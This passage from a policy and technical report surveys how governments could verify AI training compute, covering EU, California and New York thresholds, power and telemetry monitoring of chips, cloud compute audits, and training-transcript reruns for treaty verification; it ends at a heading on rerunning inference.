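| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Nobody, unless the state office asks for it | No duty to publish it | Much the same as in California |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations for most models | Federal government, as part of reports on training | No duty to publish it | Results of safety tests |

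The 3.5 × 10^25 example is above the EU threshold and below all the American ones. At the same speed and utilization, its 10,000 chips would need about 257 days to reach 10^26.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice can come before training because developers plan large runs and set aside chips well in advance. The guidelines therefore tell developers to estimate the total before the main run begins. A treaty verifier would benefit from the same arrangement, since it could object to a run before anyone broke the cap.

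Under the guidelines, the notice should contain the estimated compute and explain how the developer calculated it. If the developer disputes the classification, the Commission also has to judge what the model can do. The developer then has to show, using actual or forecast benchmark scores, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission strongly advises it to include the number of parameters and details of the training data as well. Safeguards don't help the developer's case, because the Commission considers that a risky model with good safeguards still poses a risk that someone has to manage.

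A declared total isn't final, because the Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the start of the main run, including work after release, as part of that model's lifecycle. A developer whose model starts at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP has to keep counting compute, and must notify the Commission if later training takes the total over the threshold.

Regulators can request more detail. The *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, has entries for compute, parameters, training tokens and the number of days the chips ran. The Commission's AI Office could use these to apply both formulas and compare the results. The AI Office can get the compute total to two significant digits, while national regulators can get only its order of magnitude and companies that build products on the model can't get it at all. In the example, the AI Office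 would see 3.5 × 10^25 and a national regulator would see 10^25.

The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and EU lawmakers amended the act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that refusing a request for information is enough to incur one. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

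The threshold may already be too low to single out the most advanced models. Ansari writes that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but the act doesn't adjust it automatically.

#### California and New York

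California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) count, a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to them. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The law doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or a margin of error, so California developers have to decide for themselves many of the questions that the EU guidelines address.

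Developers don't have to tell anyone how much compute they used to train a model. When they release a frontier model, they must publish a report on matters such as its intended uses and the languages it supports, but the report doesn't have to include compute. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. An outsider who finds no report from a company can't tell whether its models fall below the compute threshold or the company is breaking the law.

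By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider, among other factors, whether people other than the developer can verify who the law covers.

New York's RAISE Act copies the definition of a frontier model almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers have to register by then with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration was open.

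The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a registering company to identify itself, its addresses, its main owners and its contact people. It doesn't list compute, but the registration statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which appears to let the office require a compute figure. Even without one, registering suggests that a company has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

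A similar law in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Federal law could still override the state laws. In June, GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September. That month, Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) noted that all three states let developers meet certain duties by following equivalent federal standards.

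#### The American reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly had a national reporting requirement. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They had to tell the federal government about their training activities, how they protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests.

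The order also covered large computing clusters. Ansari gives the threshold as 10^20 operations per second combined with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed would take 100,000 of the chips in the example, so the 10,000-chip cluster would not have qualified. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order showed compute reporting was administratively workable, but adds that nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to cheat.

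The same doubt applies to current laws. Ansari found in April 2026 that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to confirm a developer's compute figure or detect an undeclared run. A government may accept unverified figures from companies it can fine or take to court, but a rival state would want to compare the declared total with what the data center's chips did.

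## How data-center logs account for computing time

A verifier could compare a developer's declared total with what its chips did, starting with records that data centers already keep. Operators track jobs, bills and temperatures to run their business, and Ansari cites research finding that cloud companies' existing data covers the core indicators for monitoring AI computing. But nobody designed these records to withstand cheating by operators, so a verifier would also need its own measurements.

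### What the logs contain

| Record | Contents | How a verifier could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Job allocation log | Which chips ran each job, and when the job started and stopped | To add up chip-hours by job |
| Billing records | Chip-hours charged to each customer | To check the allocation log against what customers paid for |
| Chip telemetry | Readings from each chip's own sensors, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed | To tell training from other work |
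| Electricity meters | Power drawn by a server, a rack or a whole building | To check which chips were active without relying on the chips' own readings |
| Network records | Data passing between chips, or in and out of the building | To check that the traffic fits the declared jobs |

Telemetry is detailed but easy to falsify. Nvidia's monitoring software can take nine readings from each chip every second, or about 700 billion readings from 10,000 chips over 90 days. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters. They test a substitute in which the verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, since a chip busy with other work tends to respond late. They present the response times as rough indicators of use rather than proof, and the puzzles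 themselves use power and computing time.

Electricity meters avoid this problem because they are physically separate from the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest attaching them to the units that distribute power to the servers, in tamper-evident cases monitored by cameras. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. To protect the owner's secrets, inspectors could follow IAEA practice and read the meters only on site, under the owner's supervision. The owner could open a random sample of the devices to make sure they don't collect anything else.

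*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier keep a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of all network traffic entering or leaving a data center.

### Comparing total computing with declared computing

For compute accounting, a verifier has to estimate how much computing a facility did and how much of it the declared jobs account for. This is hard because no sensor directly measures how fast a chip is computing. Baker and colleagues note that utilization can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the engineering.

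They describe three ways around this problem. The verifier can assume that the declared jobs ran efficiently, estimate the number of operations from power use, or check whether the chips' physical behavior fits the declared jobs.

The earlier example shows how much the choice matters. A developer declares a training run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The facility's logs show that all 10,000 chips were active for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and the developer says this one run used all of those chip-hours.

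#### Assuming that declared work ran efficiently

In the first method, the verifier counts active chip-hours and works out how many of them the declared run needed:

Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilization)

Each chip in the example can do at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. At 45 percent utilization, the declared run accounts for all 21.6 million chip-hours. If the verifier assumes a competent developer would have reached 55 percent, the run accounts for only 17.7 million. The other 3.9 million chip-hours could have supplied another 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 55 percent utilization.

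| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained | FLOP they could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 21.6 million | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 19.4 million | 2.2 million | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| 55% | 17.7 million | 3.9 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 16.2 million | 5.4 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |

Every extra percentage point allows another 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. At 58 percent, the unexplained time would be enough to train a second model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

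The verifier has good reason to assume a high figure. If it accepted 45 percent and the developer had actually reached 55, the developer could have finished the declared run with 3.9 million chip-hours left over, and the accounts would still have balanced. But assuming a high figure raises a false alarm about an honest developer that reached only 45 percent.

Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable utilization from similar runs on similar clusters, or from theoretical models of hardware performance. They expect significant error to remain. In the example, an error of five percentage points corresponds to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

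To close the gap, the developer would have to prove its efficiency. It could submit its training code to a trusted cluster and let the verifier time part of the run. Baker and colleagues say a party may need to provide two versions of the code, one that is easy to inspect and one that runs at the claimed speed. Sharing the code is sensitive because efficiency depends on trade secrets, such as how engineers divide a model among thousands of chips and keep the chips from waiting for one another. A rival who learned these techniques could get more training out of the same hardware.

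Even a timed rerun might not be conclusive, because a small trusted cluster can't fully reproduce the delays of a 10,000-chip system. The rerun also measures only how fast the submitted code runs, so the verifier would still have to judge whether the developer had faster code.

Another option is to help the developer reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with payment. This would transfer technology to a possible rival, but Baker and colleagues think the amount would be limited because developers already commonly reach about 50 percent efficiency in training.

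The formula also depends on the chip's peak speed, which a chip maker in the declaring party's country might understate. If the example's chips were 10 percent faster than their maker claimed, they could have done another 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 45 percent utilization. To check the claimed speed, the verifier could compare the chips with known ones, or strip a sample down layer by layer and scan the circuits.

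#### Estimating operations from power

In the second method, the verifier uses electricity to estimate how many operations the chips performed:

Total operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

P(t) is the power draw in watts at time t, and E(t) is the number of operations the chips perform per joule. The formula multiplies the two and adds up the results over the whole period. If the example's cluster draws 10 megawatts for 90 days, it uses 7.8 × 10^13 joules. At 6 × 10^11 operations per joule, that comes to 4.7 × 10^25 operations.

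This total is higher than the declared 3.5 × 10^25 because it includes the calculations that the chips repeated to save memory. The verifier therefore has to adjust the declared figure:

Operations explained = declared operations × (hardware utilization ÷ model utilization)

Unlike model utilization, hardware utilization counts repeated operations. In the example, hardware utilization is 60 percent and model utilization is 45 percent, a ratio of 4/3, so the declared run accounts for all 4.7 × 10^25 operations.

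The most cautious verifier would set the ratio to 1, which would leave an honest developer with 1.2 × 10^25 operations to explain. But if the verifier allowed everyone a ratio of 4/3, a developer that didn't repeat any calculations could use the same 1.2 × 10^25 for something else. The agreement could set a maximum ratio or forbid repeated calculations, though that would make training considerably less efficient. Inference doesn't normally involve such repetition, so this method suits inference better than training.

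The number of operations per joule is also hard to establish because it varies with clock speed, temperature, the kind of arithmetic and how much data the chip moves. When Meta trained Llama 3, even the time of day changed the training speed by 1 to 2 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might get only a list of possibilities from the measurements, such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was running inference. The party would then have to show work that fits one of those possibilities.

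Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much this uncertainty matters. They ran matrix multiplications on one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, in 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. The energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), about a 25-fold range. They then calculated the maximum amount of hidden work that a power meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at peak speed.

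In the worst case, the upper limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's capacity, even if other checks had confirmed the declared work and its number format. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the declared format, and the chip runs some other formats faster. For hidden work in the same format, the limit was 0.66. Hidden work might not reach these limits in practice, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a case that hid at least 0.41 of capacity.

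With much tighter restrictions, including letting the verifier rerun the declared work under known operating conditions, the upper limit fell to 0.059. The cluster in the example could do 7.8 × 10^25 operations at peak speed. If the A100 results applied to it, a power meter alone might miss up to 9 × 10^25 operations in the worst case, or 4.6 × 10^24 with all the restrictions. These totals include low-precision operations and repeated work, so they aren't directly comparable with declared training FLOP.

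The study used a single chip, measured power with its built-in sensor and had no control over its clock speed. Still, the worst-case figure is so large that a verifier couldn't safely count operations from power alone. Rerunning the declared work helps a great deal, but it again requires access to the developer's code.

#### Matching the declared jobs' physical signatures

The third method counts the time during which the chips behaved as the declared jobs should make them behave:

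Chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the expected physical signature of a verified job

A signature might be a pattern of power draw over time, or of data moving in and out of the chips. The verifier could record it by running the declared job on similar hardware in a trusted cluster, or the developer could predict it from a model of the workload. If the declared run's signature appeared throughout the 21.6 million chip-hours, the verifier would have evidence that the run used all of them and wouldn't have to guess what utilization is reasonable.

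The developer would still have to allow its code to run on the trusted cluster, or reveal enough about the job for others to trust a predicted signature. Baker and colleagues do not settle whether a party could fake a signature while using fewer chip-hours. They suggest combining signatures with the efficiency assumption, since a software change that made training unexpectedly efficient might also change the job's signature.

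Some chips in an AI data center may be doing non-AI scientific computing, such as climate simulations. Baker and colleagues suggest that parties could move these jobs to ordinary processors. Otherwise, the verifier could inspect the code, if it isn't sensitive, or develop a separate way to check each kind of job.

### Experiments on recognizing training

Most experiments so far have tested a simpler task called workload classification, which means using physical measurements to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing something else. Recent experiments suggest that power monitoring alone can be enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing when the verifier has a detailed record of how power changes over time. Ansari had written in April 2026, before these experiments, that it couldn't.

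In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a chip closely related to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples a second. The traces covered training and inference with 17 language models, plus 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier first separated AI from non-AI traces, then training from inference. It was 97 percent accurate on models left out of its training data.

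Training stands out from inference mainly because of the optimizer update, the part of each training step in which the chip adjusts the weights. Memory speed probably limits this part, so the chip's power draw dips briefly. Inference has no such dip because it doesn't change the weights.

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari reported similar accuracy in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using chips' built-in telemetry sampled only once a second. They collected more than 1,400 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, in machines with up to eight chips. Their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2 percent accuracy. On chip models left out of its training data, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate on ordinary workloads.

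Training is recognizable partly because it takes about three times as much computing per token as inference, and so roughly three times as much energy. But the results assume that the operator can't forge the telemetry. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the tamper-resistant hardware and verified software needed to guarantee this don't exist yet.

Metering a whole building's power would be simpler. In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this idea in simulations (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, usually about once a second. The building's power draw rises and falls with this cycle, and their detector tracks the cycle even when its speed changes. From five minutes of simulated data, the detector found at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.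 The meter would need to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

No one has confirmed these results in a real data center. Kimpson and colleagues took the power pattern of training from published research but had to build their own model of inference, which they haven't compared with real measurements. The detector also responds to anything with a similar rhythm, which could include large batches of ordinary inference.

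### Checking chips against what the operator declared

In the running example, the developer has declared that all 10,000 chips were training, and the verifier wants to know whether they spent 3.9 million chip-hours training some other model. A detector that only recognizes training wouldn't answer that question.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports 23.4 hours of recordings of the current drawn by one H200 GPU. Kimpson used recordings of permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle) to build a monitor that flagged anything different. The monitor was not taught to recognize training.

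The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows that contained training. In a test on continuous recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

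The monitor's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97 percent of declared idle time, which a verifier would quickly notice. But if the recordings contained undeclared training, the monitor could miss hidden training later without raising any alarm on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and periodically run known training to check that the monitor still detected it. They would also need recordings from several days, because a monitor that relied on a single session flagged 29 percent of the same text-generating work on other days.

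The permitted work didn't include training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could distinguish a declared training run from a secret one. That is probably harder than distinguishing training from inference, because two training runs are more alike.

The researchers also tested whether their detectors could find training that someone had disguised:

| Study | What it measured | Detection of disguised training |
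|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Telemetry from up to 8 chips | 95% on average for disguises left out of the classifier's training data; 43% to 87% for the hardest |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | At least 99% for three of four disguises left out of the training data; 48% to 88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | A building's power, in simulation | As low as 27% of five-minute windows for the hardest disguise; at least 87% of such runs within a day |
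| Kimpson | Current to one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second windows |

The last result is less impressive than it appears because Kimpson tested neither the disguise that most hindered detection in the first two studies nor an operator who adapted to the monitor.

Disguising training usually made it less efficient. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. In a small-scale test, the disguises that worked best in the simulated data center required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model. A party with plenty of chips and time might accept this inefficiency, but it would have to hide a larger run for longer.

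### From one chip to a data center

Results from one chip don't show how well a method would work across a whole facility, partly because false alarms add up. If each of the example's 10,000 chips had its own monitor, and each monitor raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, as Kimpson estimates, inspectors would receive about 2.5 million in 90 days. The true rate could be quite different, because the estimate comes from a single alarm. A verifier could respond only when many chips raised an alarm together, but nobody has tested how much secret training that would miss.

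In some ways a large cluster should be easier to monitor than a single chip. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, which makes their activity distinctive. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several chips, a higher rate than for the hardest single-chip cases. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power draw of one A100 by only about 0.4 percent. They expect a much larger swing in a synchronized cluster, where chips have to stop and wait for each other.

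But a building's meter combines the power of thousands of chips with that of everything else on the same supply. It might take ten readings a second, compared with 10 million for the probe on the H200. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that if a facility is allowed to do some training, their detector can't match a rhythm to a particular run or measure the run's size. The verifier would have to estimate the size from total energy use, the weak method they tested on the A100.

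More detailed measurements would reduce these errors but would require much more equipment. Baker and colleagues say a few standard electricity meters might cover a whole data center, while measuring each chip precisely could require changing its server's design. Fine-grained sensors can also expose secrets about the model.

The workloads were also small. Gargiulo and Kulp's models had 4 billion to 21 billion parameters and Kimpson's had 168 million, compared with 540 billion in the running example. All the chips came from Nvidia, so the experiments provide little evidence about Huawei chips.

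### Auditing the computing that cloud companies sell

Cloud companies' logs could show who used the chips that a registry lists only by owner. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits" that would total the computing each customer received.

The cloud company would link its allocation logs and billing records to each customer's identity. It would then convert the chip-hours into FLOP with the hardware formula and check that the customer's jobs added up to the hours billed. Twice a year it would report the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor, although BIS has no system for accrediting auditors yet.

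Avellar and Grunewald designed the audits for export controls. The United States might, for example, let a foreign cloud company buy American chips on condition that it sells no more than a certain number of FLOP to customers outside the United States. The rule that took effect in November 2026 depends instead on how much processing capacity a data center provides to certain customers. An inspector can check capacity against a limit by looking at which chips a customer had, but checking a FLOP limit also requires a figure for utilization.

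If a cloud company can't measure utilization, it could estimate the figure from power use or apply a standard one. The company would report the example run as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP with a standard figure of 30 percent, or 4.3 × 10^25 with 55 percent, instead of 3.5 × 10^25. A high standard figure guards against undercounting, but it could make an inefficient customer appear to exceed a limit when it hadn't.

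Customers can also divide their work among several cloud companies. If three companies each hosted a third of the example run, each would report about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and none would know the total. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud companies to share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Ansari notes that customers can spread their work across countries too, so a treaty would probably need an international version of this system.

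Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective against evasion and relatively invasive. They suggest auditing only customers who use more than a set number of chip-hours in a quarter, in places with a high risk of prohibited use.

The audits work best when the customer is under suspicion and the cloud company is honest. Rahman and Tajdari point out that someone who rents chips controls only the software running on them, while the owner could forge the telemetry. Google owns its chips and trains its own models on them, so it would be both the customer and the company writing the report. A verifier would need external meters or reruns of the declared work to check Google's report.

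## How training transcripts show what a run did

A verifier can rerun a developer's declared work only if the developer has kept a detailed enough record of it. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) introduced the idea of using such a record, called a training transcript, to check an international agreement. In this design, AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights they are working on. The developer keeps a transcript that accounts for each copy, and the verifier reruns parts of the training it describes to check whether the transcript is genuine.

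### Weight snapshots

A chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would pause the chip at random moments and copy the weights in its memory to storage the developer controls. The firmware would also record a hash of the copy where the developer can't alter it. If the developer later gave the verifier different weights, their hash wouldn't match the recorded one. The pauses have to be random because a developer who knew when the next one was due could load harmless weights just beforehand.

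Large models don't fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only a piece of the model, called a weight shard. A verifier can't tell from a shard how big the model is or what it is for. But a shard contains millions or billions of numbers, and a run with different data or settings is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones. So the developer has to present a training history that leads to those numbers.

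When inspectors checked a random sample of registered chips, they would also read the stored hashes and make sure nobody had tampered with the logging. They could do this at the data center or have the chips sent to a neutral site. The developer would need a transcript for every snapshot the inspectors found, even from small experiments, because a shard doesn't show how large its run was.

Many of the chips in use in 2023 lacked the security features that this firmware needs, and it may be impossible to add them. Shavit also knew of no straightforward way to classify workloads, so some chips would have had to be exempt. The power-monitoring experiments of 2026 have since made progress on that problem.

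### How many chips to inspect

The verifier doesn't have to inspect every chip, because a large run leaves snapshots on thousands of them and one is enough to start an investigation. Shavit calculates the minimum number of inspections as follows:

s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the desired probability of finding at least one chip with a snapshot from the forbidden run.
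- H is the size of the run in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the party owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day.
- Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days.

The run needs at least H ÷ (a × T) chips, and dividing that number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f × Tm). Multiplying these two chances gives the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. The logarithms convert this into the number of inspections needed to find evidence with probability p, and the last factor spreads the inspections over several periods if the run is long.

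Suppose a party owns 100,000 H100s and secretly carries out a training run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. Each chip can do 10^15 FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day, so the run needs about 3,820 chips, or 3.8 percent of the total. If each chip saves an average of 0.1 snapshots a day, it has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one in 30 days. Each inspection therefore has a 3.6 percent chance of finding evidence. Reaching a 90 percent chance of detection takes about 62 inspections per 30-day period, or roughly 760 a year. Shavit's table gives 771, the figure for a run spread over a year on 314 chips.

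Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and the verifier has to monitor 20 million H100-class chips, which is close to Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of the world total in July 2026. A 30-day run at that limit would need about 38,600 chips, or 0.19 percent of the total, and the verifier would have to inspect about 15,000 chips a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the work would take about 15 inspectors, compared with the roughly 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

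When the chance of success per inspection is small, as in both examples, the formula reduces to a simple rule:

Inspections per year ≈ 2.4 × (FLOP that all the chips could do in a year ÷ H)

The number of inspections therefore doubles if the world's computing capacity doubles or if the agreement halves the limit. A low limit can make the method impractical. To catch a run of 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about the size of OpenAI's training run for GPT-3 in 2020, inspectors would have to check 24,300 of the party's 100,000 chips every year.

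The formula assumes that chips run at peak speed, so it overstates the number of inspections needed. At 40 percent utilization, the 10^26 FLOP run would occupy 2.5 times as many chips, and about 6,100 inspections a year would be enough. But snapshots from before a run reaches H don't show a violation, so the 90 percent figure applies only to runs of at least 2H. Catching runs of 10^26 FLOP this reliably would require a limit of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would double the number of inspections.

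The formula also assumes that all chips are alike, that their firmware works and that the registry is complete. Inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know about. Several companies could pool their chips for one secret run, so an international verifier would have to sample from all the world's chips rather than one company's.

A developer can do little to avoid detection by changing the number of chips it trains on. Shavit finds that using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, and that using more chips for less time raises it.

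### What a transcript contains

A snapshot from a forbidden run does not prove a violation if the developer can pass it off as part of a permitted run. So the transcript has to be complete enough for the verifier to check the developer's account.

| Part of the transcript | Contents | Use in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | The model's design, the training program, the random seed and settings such as the size of each adjustment | To repeat the same calculations |
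| Data sequence | Every batch of training data, in the order the model received it | To feed in the same data |
| Checkpoints | Full copies of the weights at regular intervals, with the running values that the training program uses to adjust them | To provide a starting point and a result to compare |

Unlike snapshots, checkpoints are saved by the developer and contain the whole model. Developers already save checkpoints routinely so they can resume a run after a failure.

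Rerunning everything would take as much computing as the original run. The verifier would instead choose some segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next. For each segment it would load the first checkpoint, train on the listed data and compare the result with the second checkpoint:

‖W′ − W‖ < ε

W is the set of weights the developer recorded, W′ is the set the verifier obtained, and ‖W′ − W‖ is the distance between them. The tolerance ε allows for small differences that arise even when everyone is honest.

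### Why proof of learning isn't enough

This method comes from proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. Someone who trained the model can produce a transcript, while a thief who has only the weights and the dataset would have to forge one. The method works if forging a transcript takes at least as much computing as training the model.

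An arms-control verifier needs a stricter proof, which Shavit calls proof of training transcript. The verifier should accept a true transcript with high probability, and making a substantially false one that usually passes should require an impractical amount of computing.

The stricter problem was unsolved in 2023 because the cheater is in a much stronger position than a thief. A developer that did a forbidden run has the real transcript and can alter it. A government might be willing to use twice the original compute to avoid detection. Proof of learning itself relied on rules of thumb, and researchers had already published ways to fool it.

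Some false accounts are simple. A developer could falsely claim that a snapshot shows a model's random starting weights, or report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a run of 3.5 × 10^25 would then appear as four permitted runs. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights that a public random-number program generates from a short seed. Developers can have good reasons to continue training an existing model, and the verifier would then also need the earlier model's transcript.

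As another safeguard, the developer could commit to its data and settings before training starts by having the chip's firmware log a hash of them. At that point the developer doesn't know which weights the snapshots will capture, so it can't design a false history to match them. A verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does.

### Progress since 2023

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) offers a partial defense against choosing training data to steer the weights toward a desired result. Its method calculates the random seed from hashes of all the training data, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single item produces a completely different order, which makes it very hard to find data that would have the intended effect.

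Researchers also found that a model temporarily memorizes what it has just seen. To measure this, they subtract the model's error on a training item from its average error on similar items it never trained on. The difference usually peaks at the checkpoint right after the model trains on the item. If the declared data doesn't produce this peak, the developer probably didn't train on it at that point. Both tests together use about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original run, because the verifier needs to sample only 1 percent of the data.

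The memorization test, tried on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, detected a transcript that joined two different runs and another with invented checkpoints. It could not detect extra data that the developer had left out of the transcript, because the verifier did not have that data to test. Rerunning the affected segments revealed the extra data. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could escape detection by adding a modest amount of data in a few segments, and they don't claim that their methods are provably secure.

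Evidence from 2026 also suggests that verifiers can't avoid rerunning segments. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tried to recognize false runs from statistics that the trainer reports at each step. None of the statistical detectors they tested could distinguish an honest run from an invented one that copied genuine statistics. Rerunning segments did catch invented runs, with a probability of at least:

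1 − (1 − q)^k

Here q is the share of segments that are false and k is the number the verifier reruns. A 90 percent chance of catching at least one false segment takes 22 reruns if 10 percent of segments are false, and 230 if only 1 percent are. The formula holds only if the trainer commits to the whole run before learning which segments the verifier will choose. The models in these tests had at most 500,000 parameters, about a millionth as many as the 540-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples.

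#### Runs that don't repeat exactly

Two honest runs with the same code, data and seed can end with different weights. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chip models add in different orders. These differences grow over many training steps. A verifier that tolerates differences this large may also miss cheating.

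Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, eliminated the differences that hardware causes between a training run and an auditor's rerun on three Nvidia chip models. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds each intermediate result and logs which way it rounded in close cases. The auditor repeats the training, using the log to round the same way, and gets exactly the same weights. The two can then compare hashes without allowing for small differences. If the hashes differ, a search through the checkpoints finds where the runs diverged.

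Srivastava and colleagues' method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and its log for GPT-2 took up about 18 megabytes per step. They tested it on two models, the larger of which had only 117 million parameters. Every frontier model has to be trained across many chips, and they left that kind of training for future work.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, allow for the differences by measuring them. They run the same honest training on several kinds of chip and record how much the gradients (the adjustments calculated for each weight) vary. A verifier then rejects any segment whose gradients differ by more than that. In their tests, OVIG caught every attack, including one designed to stay within the tolerance while changing how the model answered selected questions. Three older methods, including proof of learning and a memorization-based method, each failed to catch that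 attack in at least one setting. With a fixed training setup, OVIG wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of checks on honest training.

None of this yet amounts to proof of training transcript. Su and colleagues look only for cheating that shows up in the gradients. Their work is also meant for customers who pay someone else to train a model, where the customer sets the task in advance and the verifier checks whether the trainer followed it. Under a treaty, the suspected party would write the task description, including the code.

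Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer whose "training" program skips the training and loads finished weights hidden in the data. A rerun would still match perfectly. They suggest that verifiers accept only code with the standard structure, in which each new set of weights equals the old set plus a simple function of the gradients.

Compute accounting could make it harder to fake a training transcript. If the verifier knows that a party has no undeclared computing to spare, the party can't use vast amounts of computing to invent one. But compute accounting relies on reruns to confirm the declared work, so each check would partly depend on the other.

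#### Rerunning inference

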